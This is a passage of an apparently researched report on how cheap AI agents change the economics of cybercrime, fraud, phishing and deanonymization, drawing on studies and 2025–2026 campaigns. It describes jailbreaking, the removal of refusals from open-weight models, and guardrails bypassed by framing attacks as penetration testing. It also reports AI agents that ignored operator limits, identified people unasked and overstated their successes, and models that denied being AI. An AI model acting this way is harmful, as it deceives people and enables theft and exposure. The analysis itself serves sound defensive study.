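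Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. If 1% of tries got through independently, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 tries, which would cost less than $4. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the filter protects mainly by limiting what leaks, since a 99% block rate alone would not be much protection against a program that keeps retrying. The new filter also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

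After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale adds up scores for four things: how much a jailbreak lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores. The Amazon finding would get that rating if Anthropic's account is right.

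The draft gives a jailbreak a low score for ease of use if it needs skilled prompting and many retries. This makes sense when a person does the retrying, but an agent can retry a thousand times for $50 at five cents a try. The draft would therefore underrate some jailbreaks unless its users count an agent's effort separately from a person's. They can, however, raise a rating when they think the scores understate the danger.

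### Models that anyone can download

An attacker can avoid filters, monitoring, bans and fixes by running their own copy of an open-weight model. The copy includes the model's trained refusals, but anyone who has the parameters can remove them with further training. In 2025 Anthropic treated the theft of its parameters as a serious threat, partly because a thief would have a private model without the company's filters. A developer that publishes its model's parameters lets anyone have such a model without stealing it.

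The filters on closed models are still useful. An attacker has to choose between a weaker model that does whatever he asks and a stronger one that he must first jailbreak. The filters protect people from misuse of the abilities that only the stronger model has.

How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depends on the task. In AISI's comparison on the 32-step simulated attack, they were about seven months behind. On the task in the Amazon report, there was no gap. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 and write the same demonstration.

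Under the draft severity scale, a jailbreak becomes less serious as other tools become able to do the same thing. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it just before then would have been severe, but today the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a reasonable way to decide which jailbreaks to repair first. But a jailbreak's rating can also fall because a new open-weight model gives everyone the same ability, and that makes the public less safe. If the seven-month gap persisted, open-weight models would match the hacking skills of the best closed models of November 2026 by about June 2027, and attackers would no longer need to jailbreak those closed models to get the same help.

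## Which protections against fraud and exposure work by using up human time?

Many frauds need no jailbreak, because each message could pass for ordinary friendly conversation. Criminals have been limited instead by how many people they could get to write the messages. Websites deliberately take up visitors' time by making them solve puzzles or confirm a phone number. The time it takes to identify anonymous writers has also protected them, since hardly anyone would spend days doing it.

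### Fraud that takes weeks of conversation

In a *romance-baiting* scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment site. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* to learn how crime syndicates in Southeast Asia organise these scams. Of those interviewed, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of human trafficking.

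Workers in secure compounds send opening messages to large numbers of strangers and ask those who answer about their jobs, families and investments. They drop people who seem poor or suspicious, then write to the rest every day from a script. Once a victim trusts the worker, a senior specialist takes over and extracts the money. In one operation in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff worked on making contact and building trust.

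Building trust takes so many workers because scammers also spend time on people who never pay, as Herley noted of Nigerian scams. If a worker spends 15 minutes a day on each person for 60 days, and one in 20 eventually pays, each paying victim takes 300 hours of work, which would cost $15,000 at $50 an hour. Syndicates made this work cheap by forcing people to do it and threatening them with violence if they missed their quotas.

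In 34 interviews from late 2024 onward, every syndicate insider reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. None described a scam in which AI handled the whole trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

That may no longer be true. Suppose a model writes 40 replies a day in one conversation for 60 days and processes 3,000 tokens for each reply. That is 7.2 million tokens, which would cost about $4 to $7 at the July 2026 prices that the Bank for International Settlements bulletin gave for cheap models. If a syndicate spends $10 a day on a worker who keeps 30 conversations going, each conversation costs $20 over the same period. All these figures except the token prices are guesses, but the model would still be cheaper if it needed twice as many tokens.

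Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the work. They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that they would chat with two people for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was actually an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with software that added typing errors and delays. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also said they trusted the agent more.

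The experiment is good evidence that a model could keep up a convincing friendship for a week, but much weaker evidence that the model was better at this than a professional scammer. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. They recommended a puzzle app while the agent recommended a productivity app, so some volunteers may have just preferred one app. The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking, unlike a stranger who gets an unexpected message. Also, persuading someone to install a free app is much easier than persuading them to hand over their savings.

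According to Gressel and colleagues, criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. This figure doesn't show how much AI added to the losses, and people still did most of the talking during those years.

Automated filters offer little protection against the friendly part of a romance-baiting scam. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used moderation tools on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none correctly detected any of them. One tool flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but only because it mistook harmless remarks for things like harassment. By contrast, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contain open threats. Asking the other person whether they were an AI didn't help either. Three commercial models instructed to pose as a human denied being an AI every time.

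Syndicates still give the final stage to their most skilled people, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. They also have to launder the money. But automating the earlier stages would remove the need for buildings with hundreds of workers, which police can find and raid. That vulnerability has given victims little protection so far, since fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught.

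### Phishing messages written for one person

A phishing attack may need only one message, so most of the human work goes into learning about the recipient. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, measured how well AI can do this work in a trial on about 7,700 employees of a German university. Starting from an email address, their program searched the web, and small open-weight models then summarised what it found and wrote a message. Of the employees sent these messages, 10.0% clicked the link. For another 100 employees, a senior researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the message, and 24.2% clicked.

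The automated messages cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. If the researcher's time was worth $50 an hour, each handwritten message cost nearly $6 and each click about $24. People clicked on the automated messages less than half as often, but each click cost about one-eightieth as much.

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, from 3.9% for generic messages. This probably overstates the effect, because personalised messages went only to employees with information about them online, while most generic ones went to employees without any. The trial also sent generic messages to 600 employees who had information about them online, and about 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, personalisation raised the click rate by about two-thirds, and each extra click cost about 75 cents.

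*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that generating a personalised email costs $0.002 to $0.004. That is cheap for a criminal who wants to get into a university's network, but it is at least a hundred times the $0.00002 that Herley thought a mass spammer could afford. Personalised phishing is therefore more likely to spread to ordinary workplaces than to replace bulk spam.

Stronger models would probably do better than those in the university trial. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated messages, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group's messages. The university had also warned its staff to expect a phishing exercise, which may have lowered click rates there.

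More information about the recipient doesn't always make a message more convincing. The university employees with the most information online clicked on personalised messages about half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased more and used fewer specific details when they had a lot of material. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge simulated phishing messages that contained up to four levels of detail about their jobs. The odds that someone said they would click rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Participants knew the messages were fake, so their answers may not match what they would do with a real email.

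Refusals don't reliably stop people from using commercial models to write phishing emails. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), researchers tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers. Meta AI wrote one of the emails even though the prompt stated a malicious purpose, and that email deceived some of its recipients.

None of these trials measured losses, because a click led only to a training or research page. A thief would still need to get a password or install a program, and then find something worth stealing. Czybik and colleagues recommend defences that still work after someone has clicked, such as a second login step and strict limits on what each account can reach. Catching the messages beforehand is harder. The university's commercial spam filter flagged one of the 3,949 emails they tested it on.

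### Making people pay with effort

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making a sender's computer do a difficult calculation for every email, an approach called *proof of work*. Laurie and Clayton (2004) explain that an honest sender would hardly notice, while a spammer would run out of computing time. Proof of work seemed more practical than charging money, since even one cent per email would have cost senders $91 billion a year, according to Laurie and Clayton's slides, *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not To Work*.

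But spammers can get computing time more cheaply than many honest senders. Suppose each email takes 20 seconds of computing, so that one computer can send 4,320 a day. A charity with 100,000 subscribers would need about 23 computers running all day to send them a newsletter. A criminal with 10,000 hijacked computers could send 43 million messages a day, and the computers' owners would pay for the electricity. At that rate, the 350-million-message spam campaign that Herley described would take about eight days.

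Allen (2018), in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, wrote that the only way around proof of work he could find in Laurie and Clayton's paper was to use hijacked computers. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, wrote that their figures showed proof of work could not be a complete solution by itself.

CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out certain pictures. They were meant to require a person, so spammers hired people to solve them. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied businesses that sold solutions from human workers in real time, and argued that CAPTCHAs should be judged in economic terms. They concluded that a CAPTCHA "adds friction to the attacker's business model" (quoted in *Economics of CAPTCHA*, 2010) and so reduces the need for more burdensome defences.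 Krebs on Security (2012) reported that some workers solved these puzzles for pennies a day.

The CAPTCHA, a test of whether a visitor is human, had in effect become a small fee. If each solution costs a tenth of a cent, a million cost $1,000. The spammers in Herley's example earned about $8 per million messages, so a CAPTCHA on every message would have made their spam unprofitable. The same fee would make almost no difference to someone opening accounts worth a dollar each.

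AI models have recently become much better at these puzzles. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* reported that people solved 93.3% of its modern CAPTCHAs and that every model fell far short. By June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues) had found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of puzzles on a simple page. Models did worse on cluttered pages and harder puzzles, and worst when the website also checked how they moved and clicked.

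| Model | Simple page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Movements also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

Song and colleagues concluded that agents can't yet reliably stand in for people on protected websites. But an attacker can usually try again, and if each try has an independent 45% chance of success, five tries give a 95% chance that at least one works. Newer models have also replaced all three models in the table. Real websites can still use signals that the test left out, such as many requests coming from the same address.

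AI may matter less here than these scores suggest, because attackers could already pay people to solve the puzzles. A model lowers the price only if it can solve them for less than the workers charge. If an agent uses 20,000 tokens on a puzzle at $1 per million, the solution costs two cents, 20 times the price in the example above.

Phone verification works differently, because it requires a phone number, which an agent can't produce by working harder. A website sends a code to the number, and the new user has to type it in. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes businesses that keep thousands of SIM cards and sell these codes to anyone who wants fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of their prices, which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

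In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. The Cambridge researchers attribute high prices such as Japan's to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Prices also varied by platform, from about $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked 21% of the time and codes from another worked more than 90% of the time. If both sellers charged $0.26, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first and at most $0.29 from the second.

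At these prices, a phone check adds little to the cost of getting around bans. For the attacker in the earlier example who needed 11 accounts to get one jailbreak, phone verification would add about $3 at the American price, or $54 at the Japanese one, to the $50 cost of the tries. The attacker can usually choose the cheaper country. WhatsApp and Telegram are partial exceptions, because other users can see which country a number comes from. In the month before national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, probably because people running influence campaigns needed local numbers.

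AI can make each fake account more valuable even if it doesn't make accounts cheaper. The Cambridge researchers mention a network of 1,140 X accounts that used AI to hold automated conversations. Verifying them all would have cost $114, at the average price of $0.10 per X account. Running that many accounts by hand would have taken a large staff.

A government can raise the price of accounts by regulating SIM cards, but it can't raise the price of an agent's time in the same way. Britain banned SIM farms in April 2025. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers, but sellers based in Russia continued to sell numbers from other countries.

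### Facts that are public but scattered

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled that giving journalists the FBI's record of a man's arrests and convictions would be an unwarranted invasion of his privacy. Much of this information was already public, in court and police files around the country. But the court reasoned that scattered files have a "practical obscurity", because someone would have to search many places to put them together, and that a single computerised summary removes this protection.

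The time it takes to identify someone also protects people who write online under a pseudonym. They may mention their job in one post, their city in another and an unusual hobby in a third. A skilled investigator could often combine such clues to work out who they are, but this takes hours, so investigators have mostly done it for valuable targets.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do this work. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and had a model remove names, links and other direct identifiers from the users' writing. An agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt took minutes and cost $1 to $4, so each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6. An investigator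 who needed four hours at $50 an hour would have cost $200 per attempt.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to identify than most anonymous writers, because people who publish their real names have little reason to hide details about themselves. A smaller test used people who had been promised some privacy. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and the agent tried to identify 33 of them. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those to be correct, though they couldn't be certain.

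To search larger groups, Lermen and colleagues divided the work into steps. A model first summarises what each account reveals about its owner. A program then turns the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the accounts whose lists are most similar. Another model compares the best candidates, and the system gives an answer only if its confidence is high enough. The researchers tested it on 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99% of its answers were correct, the system found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles. An older method, which compared fixed facts such as employers and cities, found the right account for 0.1%.

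Comments are much easier to link to the same person when that person has written more. In another experiment, the researchers split each person's Reddit comments about films into two sets and tried to match them. With 90% of answers correct, they matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

An attacker often can't know whether the person he is looking for is among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one writer in 10,000 had a match, their method could find 9% of those matches with 90% of its answers correct. That estimate seems too optimistic. Among a million writers, 100 would have a match and the method would find nine of them, so 90% accuracy would allow only one wrong answer. But the researchers tested it on only 5,000 writers who had no match. Even if it made no mistakes on those,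 its true error rate could be as high as about three in 5,000. At that rate, it would give 600 wrong names among the million writers, along with the nine right ones. False positives can therefore still protect people from a search of everyone, though much less from someone who already has a short list of suspects.

An AI agent may identify a person even if nobody is interested in them. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked. They also repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. In the version with the fewest clues, agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

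These experiments measured how many people an agent could identify, not how many have since been stalked, blackmailed or fired. The risk probably rises most for people whom someone would like to expose, but not enough to spend $200 on it. A stalker may already have had time to investigate a victim, but an agent can supply skill the stalker lacks.

Websites can make bulk searches harder by limiting how much data a visitor can download, but this does little to protect a person whose posts an attacker reads one by one. AI developers could try to block requests to identify people, but Lermen and colleagues doubt this would work, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. The most reliable protection is not to publish identifying details. That comes too late for people who have posted under the same name for years, since others may already have copied their posts,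 and stronger models can search those copies later.

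## What happened when criminals began to use autonomous agents?

Experiments can test what agents are capable of, but not how criminals and spies will use them. Evidence of actual use began to appear in November 2025, when Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an attack on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company believes a group sponsored by the Chinese state carried out the attack with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The group broke into a small number of its targets.

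People chose the targets, built the software that ran the attack and jailbroke the model. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. If people do 10 to 20% of the work, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets. That is a large gain, but smaller than the 25-fold fall in cost in the earlier example, where an agent did everything. The model also made up some passwords and presented public information as secret, so somebody had to check its results.

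Spies would have wanted to get into organisations like these anyway. The agents saved them labour, but the campaign doesn't show that saving labour endangers targets that attackers used to think weren't worth the effort.

### One operator and 460 targets

An *agent framework* is software that directs and coordinates one or more AI agents working on a goal. In 2026 a Chinese-speaking operator used a framework called Hermes Agent with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gave the agent orders through a messaging app. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the operator had tried to attack more than 460 targets, partly with the agent and partly by hand.

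Unit 42 recovered the log of one session from May 7. The agent began with a program that had a published flaw and found 84 servers running it. It couldn't break in, because the flaw worked only with certain settings. It then dropped the program because it had too few users, compared ten families of products, and picked one with about 647,000 installations, 25,209 of them in China. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese installations, checked the version on roughly 40, and found three with the flaw. Its attacks on those three failed too, as did a scan of more than 50 others.

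Every success that Unit 42 confirmed came from the operator's manual work. The operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers, about 3% of the known targets. The true number may be higher, because the operator had deleted a list of other targets. The operator attacked one victim, a Malaysian government body, by hand over several days. So the operator persisted with targets that strongly interested them and left the agent to look for easy victims.

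The agent also searched less exhaustively than we might expect. It chose a popular program over a rare one, as the criminals in Allodi and colleagues' records did, and it looked at fewer than 1% of the Chinese installations. Even an attempt that costs a few cents is worth skipping if it seems unlikely to work, and Unit 42 thinks the operator let the agent narrow its search to save computing costs.

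Unit 42 concludes that the agent only narrowly failed, since it would have got into servers with weaker settings. That is plausible, given how few servers it tried. But the team's claim that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes looks exaggerated, because a person who spent five minutes on each of the 100 sampled servers would finish in just over eight hours.

### Hundreds of print servers in three days

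PaperCut is a program that schools, libraries and offices use to manage printing. On August 27, 2026, its maker published a security advisory about flaws in the program. GreyNoise, a company that runs a network of sensors to attract and study attackers, reports that four days later someone who probably speaks Russian set AI agents to work on the flaws. The attacker started with an empty workspace and took control of the first real server, in Australia, in just under four hours.

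The main attack began the next morning. Hundreds of agents, using a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex software, got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By September 2 they had compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries, and GreyNoise had identified 395 of the organisations that ran those servers.

Few server owners had time to react. If owners install an update at the steady pace described earlier, with 90% having installed it after six months, about 94% of servers are still vulnerable after five days. If the attacker had needed several weeks to write an exploit, fewer servers would have been vulnerable, though most still would have been.

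Getting into a print server is much easier than taking over an organisation's network. The attacker collected login details from 280 of the 440 servers but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. Some of the others had better defences, and a filter run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped at least one attack. But the attacker also left many victims alone for days. Where the agents took full control, they needed between five minutes and two and a half hours, so the delays came from the attacker not following up, apparently because they could break into organisations faster than they could decide what to do with them.

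A person was still involved throughout. GreyNoise's timeline shows that the software at one point prompted the attacker for permission to continue. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* traced the same campaign to servers the attacker had left exposed, and it describes logs of the user's interruptions. The agents didn't always follow instructions. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China and Brazil, but 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on the list.

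GreyNoise doesn't know what the attacker wanted. They may have planned to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access on to other criminals.

### More than 1,200 websites for about $5,000

Reuters' *How one hacker broke into more than 100 company websites using AI* (October 19, 2026) reported a campaign in which agents did nearly all the work. The victims included the tractor maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The hacker used Cairn, an open-source framework that takes a starting point and a goal and coordinates agents until they reach it. Cairn is general-purpose, and its author says it was never meant for hacking attacks.

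*Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes how Snorre Fagerland and his colleagues at the security company NorForge searched the internet for Cairn control panels that anyone could open without a password. They found more than 20 that probably belonged to criminals. Fourteen of these, with over 1,100 attack projects, seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking operator or group. The attacks became public because whoever ran these panels carelessly left them open, which let Fagerland watch the attacks as they happened.

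Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, reports that the hacker started on September 25 with online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions to the agents were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the campaign, which seemed to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code, used about $5,000 worth of tokens.

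These numbers are enough to fill in part of the break-even formula:

s ≈ 100 / 1,200 ≈ 8%

c ≈ $5,000 / 1,200 ≈ $4

c/s ≈ $5,000 / 100 = $50

About 8% of attempts succeeded, and each attempt cost about $4, so each breach cost about $50. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives NorForge's estimate of around $5 per project, which is consistent with these figures. The earlier example also assumed $4 an attempt, but each success cost $200, so this hacker paid about a quarter as much per success.

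The Bank for International Settlements bulletin had estimated the cost of a full attack at $50 to $100 with cheap models, more than ten times as much per attempt. But the bulletin priced an attack that goes all the way through a network, while many of these agents only had to get into a website.

Hiring a person at $50 an hour would have cost much more. If every attempt took 23 hours, each would have cost $1,150, and a breach would have cost about $13,800 at the same success rate. The whole campaign would have taken 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. The agents would have had to work on about 55 sites at a time to fit that into three weeks. The true gap is probably smaller, because failed attempts may have been shorter than successful ones and a skilled person might be quicker than an agent. But the 100 successes alone would have kept one person busy for more than a year.

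The $50 covers only tokens, not the hacker's own time, the servers, the work of finding suitable shops or the cost of turning access into money. If preparation and equipment cost $10,000, they would add $100 to each breach. The total of $150 would still be far below $13,800.

We know much less about what the hacker gained. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took, if any. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja said the hack affected a separate site that held only product support information, and Cummins was investigating a site that an outside supplier ran for it. Two smaller businesses confirmed that the agents had broken in. Fagerland said the hacker seemed to want lasting access to shops' payment systems in order to make money from it later.

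In September the Israeli company Gambit Security reported another campaign, in which a criminal using agents had breached 25 companies and stolen at least 600,000 credit card records, an average of at least 24,000 per company. If a breach costs $150 and yields 24,000 records, the thief breaks even by selling them for about 0.6 cents each. Much of the total probably came from a few large thefts, though, and a support site that stores no card records is worth nothing to a card thief.

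### How the tools spread

Criminals can use a framework that someone else built. On July 26, 2026, a Chinese developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free framework for *penetration testing*, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one from another company. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on October 8, after a series of attacks, and denied any involvement in them.

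By then it was too late to stop the spread. Security researchers examined 184 samples and sorted them into 11 families of modified copies, and someone was selling a commercial version. One copy, downloaded about 9,000 times, had a backdoor that let outsiders take over the computer running it, so some would-be hackers may have become victims themselves. A developer can disable a closed model for everyone within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can do that with a program that thousands of people have already copied.

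On November 13, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned that various attackers had used ARTEX against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others since at least August. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet. Most of the attackers' consoles used Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek, which the FBI says showed no noticeable guardrails when the user described the work as penetration testing.

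The alert's clearest measure of harm comes from South Korea, where attackers took about 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions. According to YAC News, the FBI credits its information on this case to the security companies CrowdStrike and Zscaler and to CERT-EU, which handles computer emergencies for the European Union's institutions.

States used ARTEX too. In *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), Microsoft blamed a group it calls Storm-0940 for an attack on ConnectWise, whose software helps other companies manage their computers. Breaking into a supplier like this can give an attacker a way into its customers' systems. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that the group is aligned with the Chinese government and has been active since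 2021. Microsoft said that most of the group's attempts failed, but that it gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations, in several cases in less than three hours.

Google's wording changed over the same months. Its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published in October, says that in September the company had seen the more advanced attackers "beginning to transition" from simple prompts to agents. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, says in its title that agent activity "Crosses a Significant Threshold" and describes attackers as increasingly deploying autonomous frameworks. Kidwai's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026) summarizes the message as "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

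Ten weeks is a short time for such a change, and part of it may be a difference in emphasis. CyberInsider reported that the September research already included a criminal who had used several agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. The clear changes by November were that anyone could download a ready-made framework and that researchers had caught many people using one.

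Kidwai also reports that attackers exploited more than 20 *zero-days* in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month a year earlier. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the product's maker has a fix. The rise doesn't show that agents found the flaws, and one month may be unusual. The PaperCut attacker and Unit 42's operator both relied on flaws already public, which fits the British finding that AI-assisted attacks that autumn used no new weaknesses.

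### Comparing the campaigns

| Campaign | Targets tried | Reported successes | Known cost | What people did | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | About 30 organisations | A small number | Unknown | Chose targets and made four to six key decisions per campaign | Anthropic |
| One operator, 2026 | More than 460 | Data from 3 organisations, commands run on 11 servers | Unknown | Carried out every successful attack | Unit 42 |
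| PaperCut, August–September 2026 | Unknown | 440 servers, with full network control at 12 organisations | Unknown | Directed and interrupted the agents | GreyNoise |
| Online shops, September–October 2026 | More than 1,200 sites | More than 100 sites | About $5,000 in tokens | Chose the type of site and wrote short instructions | Snorre Fagerland |
| Storm-0940, from September 2026 | Hundreds of organisations | "Many", though most attempts failed | Unknown | Unknown | Microsoft |

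The figure of $50 per breach comes from the only one of the five campaigns with a known cost. The success rates aren't comparable, because success means control of a single website in one row and access to an organisation's whole cloud system in another.

The agents also saved different kinds of work in the two attacks. In the PaperCut attack, they mainly shortened the preparation, to an afternoon. Once criminals have a working exploit, an ordinary script can try it on hundreds of servers, as criminals were doing long before they had AI. The online shops differed from one another, so each had to be studied separately, and the agents reduced the work needed for each target. The shop campaign is therefore better evidence that agents can make careful attacks on a mass scale, even though the PaperCut attack had more victims.

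It is less clear that agents can replace skill. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks. But some attackers seem to have had experience already. The operator Unit 42 described calls himself a security researcher, and the PaperCut attacker reused a list of countries from earlier campaigns. In August, Gambit reported that Russian-speaking extortionists had used the AI programming tool Cursor to break into seven organisations. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* interprets that case as experienced criminals using agents to skip slow manual steps. Cisco's research team, Talos, found that people misusing AI varied widely in sophistication, depending on how much they already knew.

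The shop campaign is the best evidence on the other side. Some of what the agents did impressed Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades. In one case they failed to get in through a large company's main application, searched for other systems connected with the company, and spent hours working out a subtle weakness in one of them. The hacker's short instructions can't have contained that solution, but the hacker may still have needed skill to set up 14 control panels and maintain a steady supply of suitable targets.

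### How far can we trust the reports?

Most of these figures come from companies that sell security products and benefit when customers are worried. Unit 42's report on an agent that never broke into anything also advertises the products of Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic had a different interest, since its report presents Claude as a tool for defence as well as a danger. Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, and a day later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

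The number of reports also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The FBI alert takes most of its case details from companies, and news stories then cite the FBI. The finding that some attacks took less than three hours appears in all of these places, but it comes only from Microsoft.

Researchers mostly see careless attackers. Unit 42 discovered its operator because his agent exposed his whole working folder when asked to share some files, revealing his target lists and passwords for other services. NorForge read panels without passwords, Blackpoint Cyber followed exposed servers, and Gambit recovered a server belonging to the criminals it was studying. Fagerland saw no obvious sign of state hackers among the open panels, and assumed that such hackers know how to secure their own. Attackers who protect their own systems are probably better at breaking into other people's, so the observed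 success rates may understate theirs. But campaigns that achieve nothing rarely make the news, which pushes the published rates up.

Counting tools is an even less reliable way to measure crime. Some of the open Cairn panels belonged to legitimate testers and exposed their clients' weaknesses to anyone who looked. The 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles may also include many run by legitimate testers or curious people, and the count misses criminals who keep their consoles hidden.

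Agents can also wrongly conclude that they have succeeded, as Anthropic found. A Cairn panel shows when the agents assess their goal as met, and most of the companies Reuters identified did not reply to its questions, so some of the 100 breaches may not have happened. Even if half were false, each real breach would have cost only $100 in tokens instead of $50.

Confusing attempts with breaches has caused larger errors. After Microsoft's report on ConnectWise, headlines announced that a Chinese AI agent had hacked 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants (organisations' accounts with Microsoft's office software). Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) pointed out that the report's claim was narrower. One version of the FBI alert says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants. The version reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI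 warning* (2026), six days after the alert came out, says the attack "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to them. An attempted sign-in may fail, so the second wording is compatible with far fewer victims.

People may also blame AI for trouble it didn't cause. The FBI published its alert during a run of outages that affected Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence linked any of them to ARTEX, and that technical faults explained several.

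These problems make it hard to say how much damage agents have done, but they cast less doubt on the claim that agents can break into real organisations cheaply. GreyNoise could identify nearly all the PaperCut victims by name and worked with other companies to warn them. Reuters independently identified the shop hacker's victims, and several confirmed an incident.

### Would human attackers have left these victims alone?

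If attackers' limited time had been protecting people, cheap agents should harm victims nobody would have attacked by hand. The 2025 espionage campaign doesn't fit this prediction, because its targets were valuable enough for human spies to attack. The same is true of Storm-0940, whose victims worked in fields such as defence, aerospace, finance and energy.

The shop campaign fits better, though its victims weren't the smallest or most obscure sites. In a typical task on the Cairn panels, the agents were told that the sites were real shops, that their traffic was between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and that a program had checked that they accepted orders. The hacker had apparently used cheap automatic sorting to leave out sites with nothing to steal. Sorting like this helped turn a loss into a profit in the earlier example of rare victims. It also means that a tiny shop might have escaped attack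 even at $4 an attempt.

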